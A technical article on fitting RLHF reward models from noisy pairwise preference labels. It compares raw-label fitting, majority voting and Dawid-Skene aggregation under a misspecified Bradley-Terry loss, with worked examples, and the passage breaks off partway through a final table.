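# Aggregating noisy preference labels before fitting a reward model: does Dawid–Skene-style aggregation protect against a misspecified loss?

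## From rater comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgments of model responses. Raters read two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that scores responses, so that preferred responses score higher. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that this approach is practical because people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one.

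Raters make mistakes and disagree, so developers often show the same pair to several raters and combine their answers into one label, by majority vote or a more elaborate method, before fitting a reward model. They usually do this to get cleaner data. Cheng and Duchi (2026) give another reason in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*: combining labels can keep a fitted model correct even when the fitting procedure makes a false assumption about how people choose. Their theorems mostly concern classification, so applying them to reward models requires some setup.

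### Comparisons, and why raters disagree

In a comparison, a rater reads one prompt and two responses and says which response is better. Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answers that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and adds that political positions can change. The rater prefers GPT-4's answer.

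Most people would presumably choose the same way there, but on other comparisons they split. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets for which they could get every rater's answer. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five raters each. Counting only disagreements in which at least one rater held more than a slight preference, they found that raters disagreed about the winner on 39% of the MultiPref comparisons and 24% of those in HelpSteer2.

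Much of this disagreement is a matter of taste. Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of the disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each, and found that response length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. Raters disagreed about which response they preferred, and neither group was wrong. Errors in the responses, which some raters catch and others miss, played a part in only 14% and 24% of the cases, respectively.

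Noise also comes from raters who are careless or have no real opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answer questions they have no opinion about, or make up an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They found that the inconsistency leaned in one direction, whereas much of any purely random noise would be expected to cancel out.

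Raters also differ in skill. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, note that PRISM's 1,500 participants come from 75 countries and vary in expertise and attentiveness. They model this variation as differences in how reliably each person picks the response with the higher reward. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes random from systematic variation. The distinction matters when combining labels because adding votes averages out random errors but doesn't remove a tendency that most raters share.

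### The Bradley-Terry loss

To get from answers to scores, developers need some assumption about how a difference in quality shows up in people's choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalized in 1952. Write x for the prompt, a and b for the two responses, and r for the reward. Then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

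The S-shaped curve σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2.2, it has a 90% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) starts from one explanation of the formula, in which each rater perceives the quality of each response plus some random noise and picks whichever seems higher. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a particular lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities are exactly logistic.

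Fitting means choosing r to make the observed answers as probable as possible, or equivalently to make the total of

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

as small as possible. If the reward model puts the chosen response ahead by 2, that answer costs 0.13. If it puts the chosen response behind by 2, the answer costs 2.13. When a share p of raters prefers a, the average cost on that comparison is the cross-entropy −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(Δ)), with Δ the reward difference between a and b. Taken alone, it is smallest where σ(Δ) equals p.

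Now suppose the reward is linear. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into a long list of numbers, its features φ(x, y) (4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B), and the reward is a weighted sum θ·φ(x, y) with weights θ that developers fit. The reward difference becomes θ·z, where z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, b) is the difference between the two responses' features. Code the label as Y = +1 if the rater chose a and Y = −1 if the rater chose b, and the loss is

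log(1 + exp(−Y θ·z)).

This is logistic regression, a standard method for sorting inputs into two classes, with z as the input and no intercept. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces linear scores to Springall in 1973 and the logistic-regression view to Bockenholt in 1988. Under this view, any theorem about linear classifiers without an intercept also applies to linear rewards, with z as the input, provided that feature differences can meet the theorem's conditions on the input.

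The transfer is less automatic when developers train the reward model's whole network, as they commonly do. A general classifier can compute any function of a pair of responses, whereas a reward model has to score a and b separately with the same network and then subtract one score from the other.

The loss does not change if we swap the two responses and flip the label to match, because z becomes −z and Y becomes −Y, which leaves the product Y θ·z the same. A dataset can therefore list the winner first every time, or list the responses in random order, and the fitted reward will be identical. This property depends on the symmetry σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, require this symmetry of pairwise comparison models in general, because a beating b and b losing to a are the same event. The plain model therefore cannot represent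 a rater who favours whichever response comes first on the screen, since that would take an intercept, which breaks the symmetry.

### Four definitions and some wrong assumptions

The logistic curve is one choice of link function, the curve that turns a reward difference into a probability of being preferred. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, for example, uses the cumulative normal curve instead. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, require only that a link equal one half at zero, lie above one half for positive differences and below it for negative ones. A rater is then always more likely to pick the better response than the worse one, though the margin may be small.

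Developers want a reward model that, at a minimum, misorders few pairs. They cannot train on that error directly because it is flat almost everywhere. If a reward difference moves from −0.10 to −0.05, the pair is still misordered, so the error gives the training algorithm no signal that the change helped. Developers therefore minimize a surrogate loss, a smooth loss that stands in for the error. One example is the Bradley-Terry loss, which falls from 0.744 to 0.718 for the same change.

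A surrogate loss is consistent if minimizing it with unlimited data also minimizes the error one cares about. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a in a single comparison. The Bradley-Terry loss is then smallest at a reward difference of log 1.5, about 0.41, which is positive, so the pair comes out in the majority's order. For binary classification, Cheng and Duchi quote a general result from Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe that a convex loss of this kind is consistent exactly when it slopes downward at zero, as the logistic loss does. But the result assumes that the classifier can be any function, so that it can fit each input separately. A linear reward has one θ for all comparisons, and a θ that fits most of them can still put some in the wrong order.

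Loss misspecification is a mismatch between the choice probabilities that the loss assumes and those that produced the labels. Suppose raters follow the logistic curve on 80% of comparisons but lose attention and guess at random on the other 20%. The true link is then 0.1 + 0.8σ(t), which meets all of Cheng, Asi and Duchi's requirements but differs in shape from the logistic curve. At a reward difference of 6, the logistic curve predicts about one wrong answer in 400, while these raters give one in ten. Each wrong answer adds about 6 to the loss, nearly nine times what a 50–50 prediction would add, so a modest number of them can change the fitted θ substantially. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) proposes one response, which is to learn the link from the data together with the scores, assuming only that the link never decreases.

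The curve can also fit each rater without fitting their pooled labels. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes simulated raters with a "temperature" that divides the reward difference. If a rater at temperature 1 labels a pair correctly 90% of the time, a rater at temperature 2 does so only 75% of the time, and pooling one rater of each kind gives 82.5% correct labels. For a pair with twice the reward difference, the two raters are right 98.8% and 90% of the time, or 94.4% on average, but a single logistic curve that matches the first pair would predict 95.7%. The gap is small, but no single temperature fits both pairs, because an average of different logistic curves is not logistic. The model in Liu, Lu and Sun's paper has the same structure, with a scale for each rater in place of the temperature. It also allows a negative scale for people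 who tend to prefer the worse response, and such a rater doesn't satisfy even the loose definition of a link.

Sometimes no reward function can fit the preferences, whichever link function is used. If three raters rank three responses as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B, each ranking is coherent, but two thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Dong and colleagues work through these probabilities. Under Bradley-Terry, each of the three reward differences would have to equal log 2, for a total of 3 log 2, but the differences around any loop must sum to zero. Majority voting doesn't help here, because the majority labels form the loop.

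In a milder version of this problem, a scalar reward can match the majority's ordering but not the choice probabilities. Suppose three quarters of raters rank the responses A, B, C and the rest rank them in reverse, so every pair splits 75 to 25. Under Bradley-Terry, 75% shares for A over B and B over C imply a 90% share for A over C, because the reward gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. No other strictly increasing link fits all three shares either. A reward that ranks A above B above C still agrees with the majority on every pair.

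The fitting procedure does not reveal any of these mismatches. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the Bradley-Terry assumption fails, minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss gives the reward whose implied probabilities are closest to the true ones. They define closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between probabilities, averaged over comparisons according to how often each appears in the data. This reward is a sensible compromise on probabilities, but it is not guaranteed to score the preferred option higher in every pair, and it can change depending on which pairs are collected.

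### Two ways to use several raters' labels

Suppose now that a dataset has n distinct comparisons and that m raters label each one. Let Yᵢⱼ be rater j's answer on comparison i, again +1 or −1. Developers can treat each of these raw labels as its own training example and choose θ to minimize

(1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(1 + exp(−Yᵢⱼ θ·zᵢ)).

Or they can first compute a consensus label for each comparison. With majority voting this is Yᵢ⁺ = sign(Yᵢ₁ + … + Yᵢₘ), with a coin toss for ties, and θ then minimizes

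(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−Yᵢ⁺ θ·zᵢ)).

Cheng, Asi and Duchi compare the two estimators in this form. Both use the same loss and differ only in their labels.

When five raters split four to one on a comparison, the raw labels pull the reward difference towards log 4, about 1.39, from above or below. The majority label keeps pushing the difference up however large it gets, so only the other comparisons limit it. A hard consensus label, one that names a single winner, preserves the direction of the vote but not its margin, so a four-to-one vote gives the same label as a five-to-nothing vote.

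Consensus labels can also be soft, meaning that they give a probability. Averaging the loss over the m raw labels of a comparison gives exactly the cross-entropy with p equal to the share of raters who chose a, so using that share as a soft label is equivalent to training on the raw labels. A soft label makes a difference only if it is computed another way, for instance with the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates how often each rater errs and weights the answers accordingly.

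Aggregating raters' labels is common practice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent deployments reduce raters' answers to majority labels before fitting, and Zhang and colleagues describe majority voting as standard wherever several people have labelled the same example.

To say whether either pipeline gets the reward right, one needs a standard of rightness, and Cheng and Duchi use the majority. In terms of rewards, their condition of optimal predictability holds when some reward in the class under consideration ranks a above b whenever more than half of the rater population would choose a, and b above a whenever more than half would choose b. "Correct" then means finding such a reward. (Whether the majority deserves that role is open to dispute: Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that it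 depends on what the raters' judgments are for.)

This standard concerns only how responses are ranked. The weights θ and 10θ rank every pair of responses identically, but a reward difference of 0.5 under θ, which implies that 62% of raters prefer the higher-scoring response, becomes 5 under 10θ, which implies 99%. Cheng and colleagues therefore measure two errors separately, one in the direction of θ, which determines the ranking, and one in θ as a whole, including its length. The second error matters for calibration, the agreement between the preference probabilities a reward model implies and the observed shares of raters who prefer each response.

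Suppose the reward class contains a reward that agrees with every majority, and the loss is somewhat misspecified. With unlimited comparisons, does fitting to raw labels find such a reward? Does fitting to majority labels find one if the number of raters per comparison, m, also grows? Is the answer for majority labels the same when the consensus comes from Dawid–Skene and m is only a handful, as in real datasets?

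## How Dawid–Skene estimates rater errors and a consensus label

The Dawid–Skene model comes from medicine. When several doctors take the same patient's history, their records can conflict, and often nobody can look up the true answers to see which doctor erred. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates without them. Doctors who usually agree with their colleagues are probably accurate, and an answer that accurate doctors gave is probably right. Each judgment depends on the other, so the method alternates between them until both stop changing.

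The same problem later arose in machine learning with crowdsourcing, where developers have many cheap labels from people of unknown skill and no correct answers to check them against. Cheng and colleagues trace models of rater reliability back to the 1979 paper, although their main theorems use the plain majority vote.

### A table of errors for each rater

Suppose each item has one true answer, which nobody observes, and let πₖ be the share of items whose true answer is k. Each rater j has a confusion matrix cⱼ, whose entry cⱼ(k, l) is the probability that rater j answers l when the true answer is k. For example, if a doctor records chest pain for 90% of the patients who had it and 5% of those who didn't, that doctor's matrix has the rows (0.90, 0.10) and (0.05, 0.95).

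The model makes two strong assumptions. A rater's error probabilities depend on an item only through its true answer, so no item is harder than another with the same true answer. And given the true answer, raters err independently of one another. If the true answer to item i is k, the probability of all the answers to that item is therefore the product of cⱼ(k, Yᵢⱼ) over the raters who labelled it. Since k is unknown, we average over its possible values and then multiply across items:

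L = Πᵢ Σₖ πₖ Πⱼ cⱼ(k, Yᵢⱼ).

Fitting the model means choosing the shares and matrices that maximize this likelihood. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the guide to the statistical programming language Stan, gives code for the same formula.

For preference data, the "true answer" in Dawid–Skene is the two-way split of the comparisons that best explains which raters agree with which. The likelihood includes no outside check on this answer, so the split may differ from the answers most people would give.

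### Expectation-maximization, step by step

The sum inside the product makes L awkward to maximize directly, so Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximization (EM), an algorithm that alternates between estimating the hidden answers and re-estimating the model's parameters. A common version runs as follows.

1. Take the majority vote on each item as its provisional true answer.
2. Estimate each rater's confusion matrix by counting. Among the items whose provisional answer is k, cⱼ(k, l) is the share that rater j labelled l. Estimate πₖ as the share of items whose provisional answer is k.
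3. Use Bayes' rule to compute a new probability for each possible true answer to each item: qᵢ(k) is proportional to πₖ Πⱼ cⱼ(k, Yᵢⱼ).
4. Go back to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the provisional answers, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

From the second round on, the counts are fractional. If an item's true answer is A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, a rater's label on it adds 0.8 to the counts in the A row of the rater's matrix and 0.2 to those in the B row. When the algorithm stops, qᵢ is the soft consensus label, and the answer with the highest probability is the hard label.

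EM can reach different results from different starting points, although Dawid and Skene described it as "slow but sure". Each round raises the likelihood, but the likelihood can have several peaks, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) note in *Spectral Methods meet EM*. Gao and Zhou (2013) point out in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* that once a rater's estimated accuracy reaches exactly 1, it stays there, because the algorithm treats all of that rater's answers as certain. They avoid this by keeping every estimate a small distance away from 0 and 1.

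### What the model becomes for comparisons

With two possible answers, a rater's confusion matrix has only two free numbers. Suppose all raters see a comparison in the same randomly chosen order, and we code their answers as "first" or "second". The two numbers are the rater's probabilities of being right when the better response comes first and when it comes second. Random ordering makes these cases equally common, so the prior is one half each, and it ensures that they differ only in position. A rater who is unaffected by position therefore has the same accuracy in both, and the matrix reduces to a single number pⱼ. In the crowdsourcing literature, this is the one-coin model, because one biased coin describes each rater.

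A rater with position bias needs two accuracy figures, one for when the better response comes first and one for when it comes second. Suppose these are 95% and 75%. With an even prior, the rater's answer of "first" implies a 79% chance that the first response is better (0.95 against 0.25), while "second" implies a 94% chance that the second is better (0.75 against 0.05). The full confusion matrix captures this difference, which the plain Bradley-Terry model cannot represent. If developers code the answers by response and ignore position, they get a single accuracy of 85%. AI raters can have this bias too. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) cites earlier findings that language models used as judges can favour the first option regardless of its content.

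A biased rater's labels are informative only if they depend on the true category. Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* gives the example of a rater who chooses the first category 90% of the time, whichever category is correct. Under Bayes' rule, this rater's labels don't change the estimate of the true category, because each label is equally likely in either case. But a rater who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, if the model can tell which is which.

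In the one-coin case, the consensus label has a simple formula. Each answer multiplies the odds by pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ) in favour of the response that rater chose. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so with Yᵢⱼ = +1 for response a and −1 for response b,

P(a is the true answer) = σ(Σⱼ wⱼ Yᵢⱼ), where wⱼ = log(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)).

The hard label is the sign of the sum, so it is a weighted vote. A rater with accuracy 0.5 gets weight zero, and a rater with accuracy below 0.5 gets a negative weight, so their answers count in reverse. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, prove that no other rule makes fewer errors when the accuracies are known and the two answers are equally common.

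Consider three raters, one with accuracy 0.9 and two with accuracy 0.6. The first chooses A and the other two choose B. Starting from even odds, the first rater's answer multiplies the odds for A by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each of the others multiplies them by 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. The resulting odds are 9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4, so the probability of A is 0.8, even though most raters chose B. In terms of log-odds weights, the first rater's 2.20 exceeds the other two raters' 0.41 + 0.41. Six raters of accuracy 0.6 would all have to choose B to outvote the first rater.

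Passonneau and Carpenter work through a similar case with full confusion matrices, in which two annotators choose category 1 and a third, more accurate one chooses category 2. The model gives category 1 a probability of only 0.11, partly because of the prior, since category 1 accounts for just 20% of the items. With an even prior, the probability would be 0.34, which still goes against the majority.

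So far we have assumed that the raters' accuracies are known, but EM can estimate them from the labels. Suppose the same three raters label a large number of comparisons. On average, all three agree on 34% of them, the strong rater disagrees with the other two on 18%, and each weak rater disagrees with the other two on 24%. If we score everyone against the majority vote, the strong rater gets 82% and the weak ones 76%. These scores overstate the weak raters' accuracy because their own votes count toward the majority. When the strong rater disagrees with both weak raters, the first round of EM gives the strong rater's answer a probability of 0.31. That probability rises each round and passes 0.5 in the sixth. After ten rounds the estimated accuracies are 0.78 and 0.63, and it takes hundreds more to get close to the true values of 0.9 and 0.6.

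### How agreement reveals accuracy

It may seem odd that one can learn how often people are right without ever seeing a right answer. Bonald and Combes show how this works in the one-coin case. Define a rater's reliability as sⱼ = 2pⱼ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for a guesser. For two raters j and k, let Cⱼₖ be twice their rate of agreement minus 1. If they err independently,

Cⱼₖ = sⱼ sₖ.

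With three raters there are three such equations and three unknowns, and the solution for the first rater is

s₁² = C₁₂ C₁₃ / C₂₃.

In the example, the strong rater agrees with each weak rater on 58% of comparisons, and the weak raters agree with each other on 52%, so the three values of C are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Then s₁² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, which gives s₁ = 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.9 for the strong rater. This takes one calculation instead of EM's hundreds of rounds. Zhang, Chen and colleagues use the same formula to start EM in the one-coin case.

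Two raters are not enough to estimate each one's accuracy. An agreement rate of 58% tells us only that s₁s₂ = 0.16, which is consistent with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 or with 0.7 for both. Adding a third rater who guesses at random doesn't help, because a guesser agrees with everyone 50% of the time, however accurate they are. Bonald and Combes therefore require at least three raters whose accuracy differs from chance.

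They also require the average reliability to be positive. Replacing every accuracy p with 1 − p and swapping every true answer leaves the probability of the observed labels unchanged. Agreement alone therefore can't distinguish a crowd that is usually right from one that is usually wrong, so the analyst has to assume the former. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004), in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*, consider a stricter version of this assumption, which requires the correct answer to be the most likely one for each true category. Stan's guide suggests a looser version, a prior that, with two categories, sets each rater's expected accuracy at five sixths but can be outweighed by the data.

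These estimates depend on raters labelling the same comparisons. When each comparison has a single label, the likelihood depends only on how often each answer occurs, as Swartz and colleagues show. If the two responses appear in random order, a perfect rater and someone flipping a coin will both pick the first response about half the time, so these frequencies can't distinguish them. Starting EM from the majority vote conceals the problem, because the "majority" on each comparison is then the one rater's own answer, and the algorithm estimates everyone's accuracy at 100% and stops there. Learning about raters from single labels requires other information, such as the responses' features, which models that put rater skill inside the reward loss can use.

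Each rater also needs to label many comparisons. Even with an answer key, an accuracy of 80% measured on 100 items has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Without a key, more comparisons are needed. In Bonald and Combes's guarantee, if all raters are equally reliable, the number of comparisons sufficient for a given precision includes a term that grows as 1/(α²s⁴), where α is the chance that a given rater labels a given comparison. Going from raters of accuracy 0.9 to raters of accuracy 0.6 multiplies this term by 256. The α² appears because two raters' labels provide information about each other's accuracy only on comparisons that both labeled. If a pool of 100 raters labels 10,000 comparisons, with four raters drawn at random for each, any two raters share about 12 comparisons. EM combines the evidence from all pairs, so it can do better than 12 comparisons would suggest, but accuracy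 is still hard to estimate when the pool is large and each pair shares few comparisons.

### How accurate the consensus is

Even if we knew every rater's accuracy exactly, the labels would still contain errors. With the strong rater and the two weak ones, the weighted vote always sides with the strong rater, so it is wrong on 10% of comparisons, while the majority vote is wrong on 20.8%. More comparisons give better estimates of the accuracies, but getting the error on these labels below 10% requires more raters per comparison.

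Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, work out how fast the error falls as m grows. In the one-coin case, under mild conditions, the best achievable error rate behaves like

exp(−mI), where I is the average of −log(2√(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ))) over the raters.

A rater with accuracy 0.9 contributes 0.51 to mI, one with accuracy 0.7 contributes 0.087, and one with accuracy 0.6 contributes 0.020, so one rater with accuracy 0.9 contributes as much as 25 raters with accuracy 0.6. The error of majority voting also falls exponentially under similar conditions, but its exponent is smaller unless all raters are equally accurate, in which case the weighted vote and the majority vote are the same.

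This formula describes a trend for large m and is a poor guide to the error at m = 5. For five raters of accuracy 0.7, it gives 0.65, but the actual error of their majority vote is 0.16.

The gap between the two kinds of vote can be very large when most raters guess. Gao and Zhou consider a crowd in which a few experts are always right and everyone else flips a coin. Majority voting works in the limit only if the number of experts grows faster than the square root of the number of raters. At exactly the square root, say 10 experts among 100 raters, their limiting formula gives an error of about 16%, and with slower growth than that, the vote ends up no better than a coin. The Dawid–Skene error still falls exponentially in the number of experts, because the algorithm can find them and ignore the rest. (They also analyse an example, which the researcher Nihar Shah constructed, where majority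 voting wins because each rater is skilled on only one type of item.)

These results require the raters' accuracies, which in practice have to be estimated. Gao, Lu and Zhou prove that sufficiently accurate estimates give the same exponent as the true values, and that one round of EM is enough if it starts from good estimates. The guarantees therefore differ according to the starting estimates.

Gao and Zhou's starting point estimates a rater's accuracy from how often that rater gives each answer, which works when one true answer is more common than the other. In comparisons, random display order makes the two true answers equally common, and the formula then divides by zero. Their theorem also assumes that every rater labels every item and that m² log n ≤ n ≤ eᵐ, for m raters and n items. For 10,000 comparisons, this requires 10 to 32 raters per comparison. Preference datasets with three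 to five raters per comparison fall outside this range.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues avoid the first problem. For general confusion matrices, they divide the raters into three groups, average the answers within each group, and estimate each group's average confusion matrix from how the three groups' answers vary together. They use these averages to compute each rater's own matrix, then run EM. The one-coin version needs only the pairwise formula above and far fewer items. They prove that, with enough items and raters, the procedure gets every label right with high probability. The number of raters required grows with the logarithm of n, so the guarantee lapses if n grows while m stays at three or five. They also prove that if there are too few raters given their skill, every method mislabels some fixed share of the items in the worst case, however many items there are.

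The same paper's experiments are more encouraging. With 100 simulated raters and 1,000 two-answer tasks, Dawid–Skene reduced the error from 18.9% under majority voting to 7.6% when each rater labelled a fifth of the tasks. However, each task still received about 20 labels, and the simulated raters obeyed the model's assumptions. Liao, Kar and Fidler (2021), in *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets*, warn about simulated raters because, in their image-labelling experiments, raters with uniformly random errors made annotation look considerably more efficient than raters with realistic confusions did.

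Zhang, Chen and colleagues also used five real datasets with known answers. The error rates below are percentages.

| Task | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene, majority start | Dawid–Skene, three-group start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 39 | 24.1 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| Textual entailment | 10 | 10.3 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Dog breeds | 9.1 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 16.9 |
| Relevance of search results | 5.8 | 26.9 | 15.7 | 15.9 |
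| Document quality | 4.6 | 34.9 | 30.0 | 29.8 |

Dawid–Skene beat majority voting on all five tasks. The choice of starting point made little difference, although it is important in the theory. The document-quality task is probably the most similar to preference labelling, with 762 raters, two possible answers and fewer than five labels per item. It also has the highest error, which Dawid–Skene reduced by only about a seventh.

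None of these tasks involves judging preferences, though. Ba and colleagues tested a closer case by collecting verdicts from 17 AI judges on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of pairwise preferences. The judges' majority vote was wrong on 34% of all test comparisons and on 22% of the half that Dawid–Skene marked as most certain. The soft labels therefore help identify which verdicts to trust, but even a confident label is wrong fairly often. One reason Ba and colleagues give is that AI judges may share training data and stylistic tastes, and so make the same mistakes.

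### Adding item difficulty

Dawid–Skene gives a rater the same accuracy on every comparison with the same true answer. That is hard to believe of preferences, where one pair might set a correct answer against a false one and the next might offer two nearly identical paragraphs. GLAD, a model that Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, drops this assumption. As Liao and colleagues describe it, GLAD allows items to differ in difficulty as well as raters in reliability. It sets the probability that rater j is right about item i at

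σ(αⱼ βᵢ),

where αⱼ is the rater's ability and βᵢ, always positive, is the item's easiness. A rater with ability 2 is right 95% of the time on an item with easiness 1.5, and 55% of the time on one with easiness 0.1. As in Dawid–Skene, EM can estimate the parameters and the hidden answers together.

If βᵢ is the size of the reward difference between the two responses in a comparison, GLAD gives the same choice probabilities as a Bradley-Terry model with a separate scale for each rater. But GLAD has no reward function. It estimates a direction and a size for each comparison separately, so for three responses A, B and C, the estimated differences between A and B and between B and C need not add up to the estimated difference between A and C.

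With an even prior, the log-odds in favour of response a are βᵢ Σⱼ αⱼ Yᵢⱼ. Since βᵢ is positive, it can't change the sign, so once the abilities are known, the hard label is an ability-weighted vote that doesn't depend on difficulty. Difficulty does affect the soft label, which stays near one half on hard items. It also affects the estimated abilities, because a mistake on a hard item counts less against a rater than a mistake on an easy one.

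This flexibility requires GLAD to estimate an extra parameter for each comparison from that comparison's m labels. If three raters agree, their labels can't distinguish an easy comparison from agreement by luck, so with small m the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, add two more item-level effects: how sharply an item separates good raters from bad ones, and how easily a rater can guess the answer. They argue that Dawid–Skene alone fails to reproduce the distribution of real ratings, and that this biases models trained on its labels.

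## How a slightly wrong loss misleads a reward fitted to raw labels

How much a wrong link harms a reward fitted to raw labels depends on which comparisons the dataset contains. Under one convenient assumption about the feature differences, the fitted reward still ranks every pair correctly. The derivation of this result also shows what goes wrong when the assumption fails.

### When only the length is wrong

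Suppose raters choose response a with probability g(θ*·z), where θ* is the true weight vector and g is the true link, and developers fit a vector θ with the logistic loss anyway. Cheng and colleagues work out where θ ends up with unlimited comparisons. Let u be the vector of length 1 that points the same way as θ*, and let t* be the length of θ*. Every feature difference then splits into two parts,

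z = s u + w,

where the number s measures how far z extends along u, and w is the rest, at right angles to u. The true reward difference is t*s, so w has no influence on what raters choose. The assumption is that s and w are independent and that both average zero. It holds, for example, if the feature differences are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and equal variance.

At the minimum of the expected loss, the gradient is zero:

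E[z (σ(θ·z) − g(t*s))] = 0.

Each comparison contributes its feature difference times the gap between the fitted and the true probability. Now try a θ that points in the right direction but has some other length t, so that θ = t u. The fitted reward difference becomes ts, and the gap depends only on s. Since w is independent of s and averages zero, its contribution cancels, which leaves

u E[s (σ(ts) − g(t*s))] = 0.

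This equation has one unknown, t. As t grows from zero, the average of s σ(ts) rises from 0 towards half the average of |s|. The average of s g(t*s) lies between those limits as long as raters sometimes pick the worse response, so exactly one positive t solves the equation. The logistic loss is convex, so a point with zero gradient is the minimum. The fitted vector therefore points in the right direction but may have the wrong length.

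If raters guess on 20% of comparisons, as in the earlier example, and the true reward differences are normally distributed with standard deviation 2, solving the equation numerically gives a fitted vector 64% as long as the true one. A true reward difference of 3 shrinks to 1.9, but every pair keeps its order. The same derivation covers raters with different links, such as the mixed temperatures discussed above, because g can be the average of their curves. However, it requires all raters' choices to depend on the same θ*.

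With a limited dataset, the wrong link still adds error to the fitted direction. Cheng and colleagues show that the variance of this direction is proportional to the sum of two terms, divided by the number of comparisons n. One term comes from the randomness of individual answers and shrinks as 1/m. The other comes from the mismatch between the fitted and true probabilities, and adding raters doesn't reduce it. Even if a million people labelled each comparison, the logistic curve would still not match the share who preferred each response. In a finite dataset, these errors would correlate by chance with some part of w, and only adding more comparisons would average out that correlation.

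Randomly ordering the responses makes z average zero, but it does not guarantee independence. Suppose that s is a gap in accuracy and that w includes a gap in length. If the length gap is proportional to the accuracy gap, plus independent noise, we can split z along a different vector and repeat the argument, as Cheng and Duchi do for correlated Gaussian features. But suppose that the more accurate response is longer only when the accuracy gap is large. With the raters who sometimes guess, the logistic curve is overconfident at those large gaps, and the fit can correct this by putting a negative weight on length, even though no rater cares about length.

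### Three responses and the majority's order

In the next example, each response has its own freely chosen reward, with no features involved, so the model is as flexible as a reward function can be. One prompt has three responses, A, B and C, and the dataset contains each pair equally often. In the population of raters, 51% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 67% prefer A to C.

These shares come close to the Bradley-Terry model. Given the first two, the model implies 70.8% for A over C, and the actual figure is 67%. The shares can also arise without careless raters. Suppose A is a long answer, B a medium one and C a short one, and 51% of people rank them A, B, C; 16% rank them B, A, C; 3% rank them B, C, A; and 30% rank them C, B, A. Everyone has a consistent taste for some length, and these rankings produce exactly the shares above. The majority's order is A, B, C, so there is a reward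 that agrees with every majority.

The Bradley-Terry fit nevertheless puts B first. To see why, note that the slope of the loss on one pair, with respect to the reward difference Δ, is simply σ(Δ) − p, where p is the observed share. The reward of A appears in two pairs, and at the minimum the slopes from those pairs must cancel:

[σ(r_A − r_B) − 0.51] + [σ(r_A − r_C) − 0.67] = 0.

So the fitted chances of A beating B and of A beating C must add up to 0.51 + 0.67 = 1.18. B's chances must add up to 0.49 + 0.70 = 1.19, and C's to 0.63. The fit must reproduce the sum of each response's win rates, but it can miss the individual shares.

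A response with a higher fitted reward has a higher fitted chance of beating each opponent, so the sum of its fitted chances is higher too. The fitted rewards must therefore follow the same order as the summed win rates. B's sum is larger than A's, so B gets the higher reward. Solving the equations gives rewards of 0.770 for A, 0.784 for B and 0 for C.

| Pair | Observed share | Fitted probability |
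|---|---|---|
| A over B | 51% | 49.65% |
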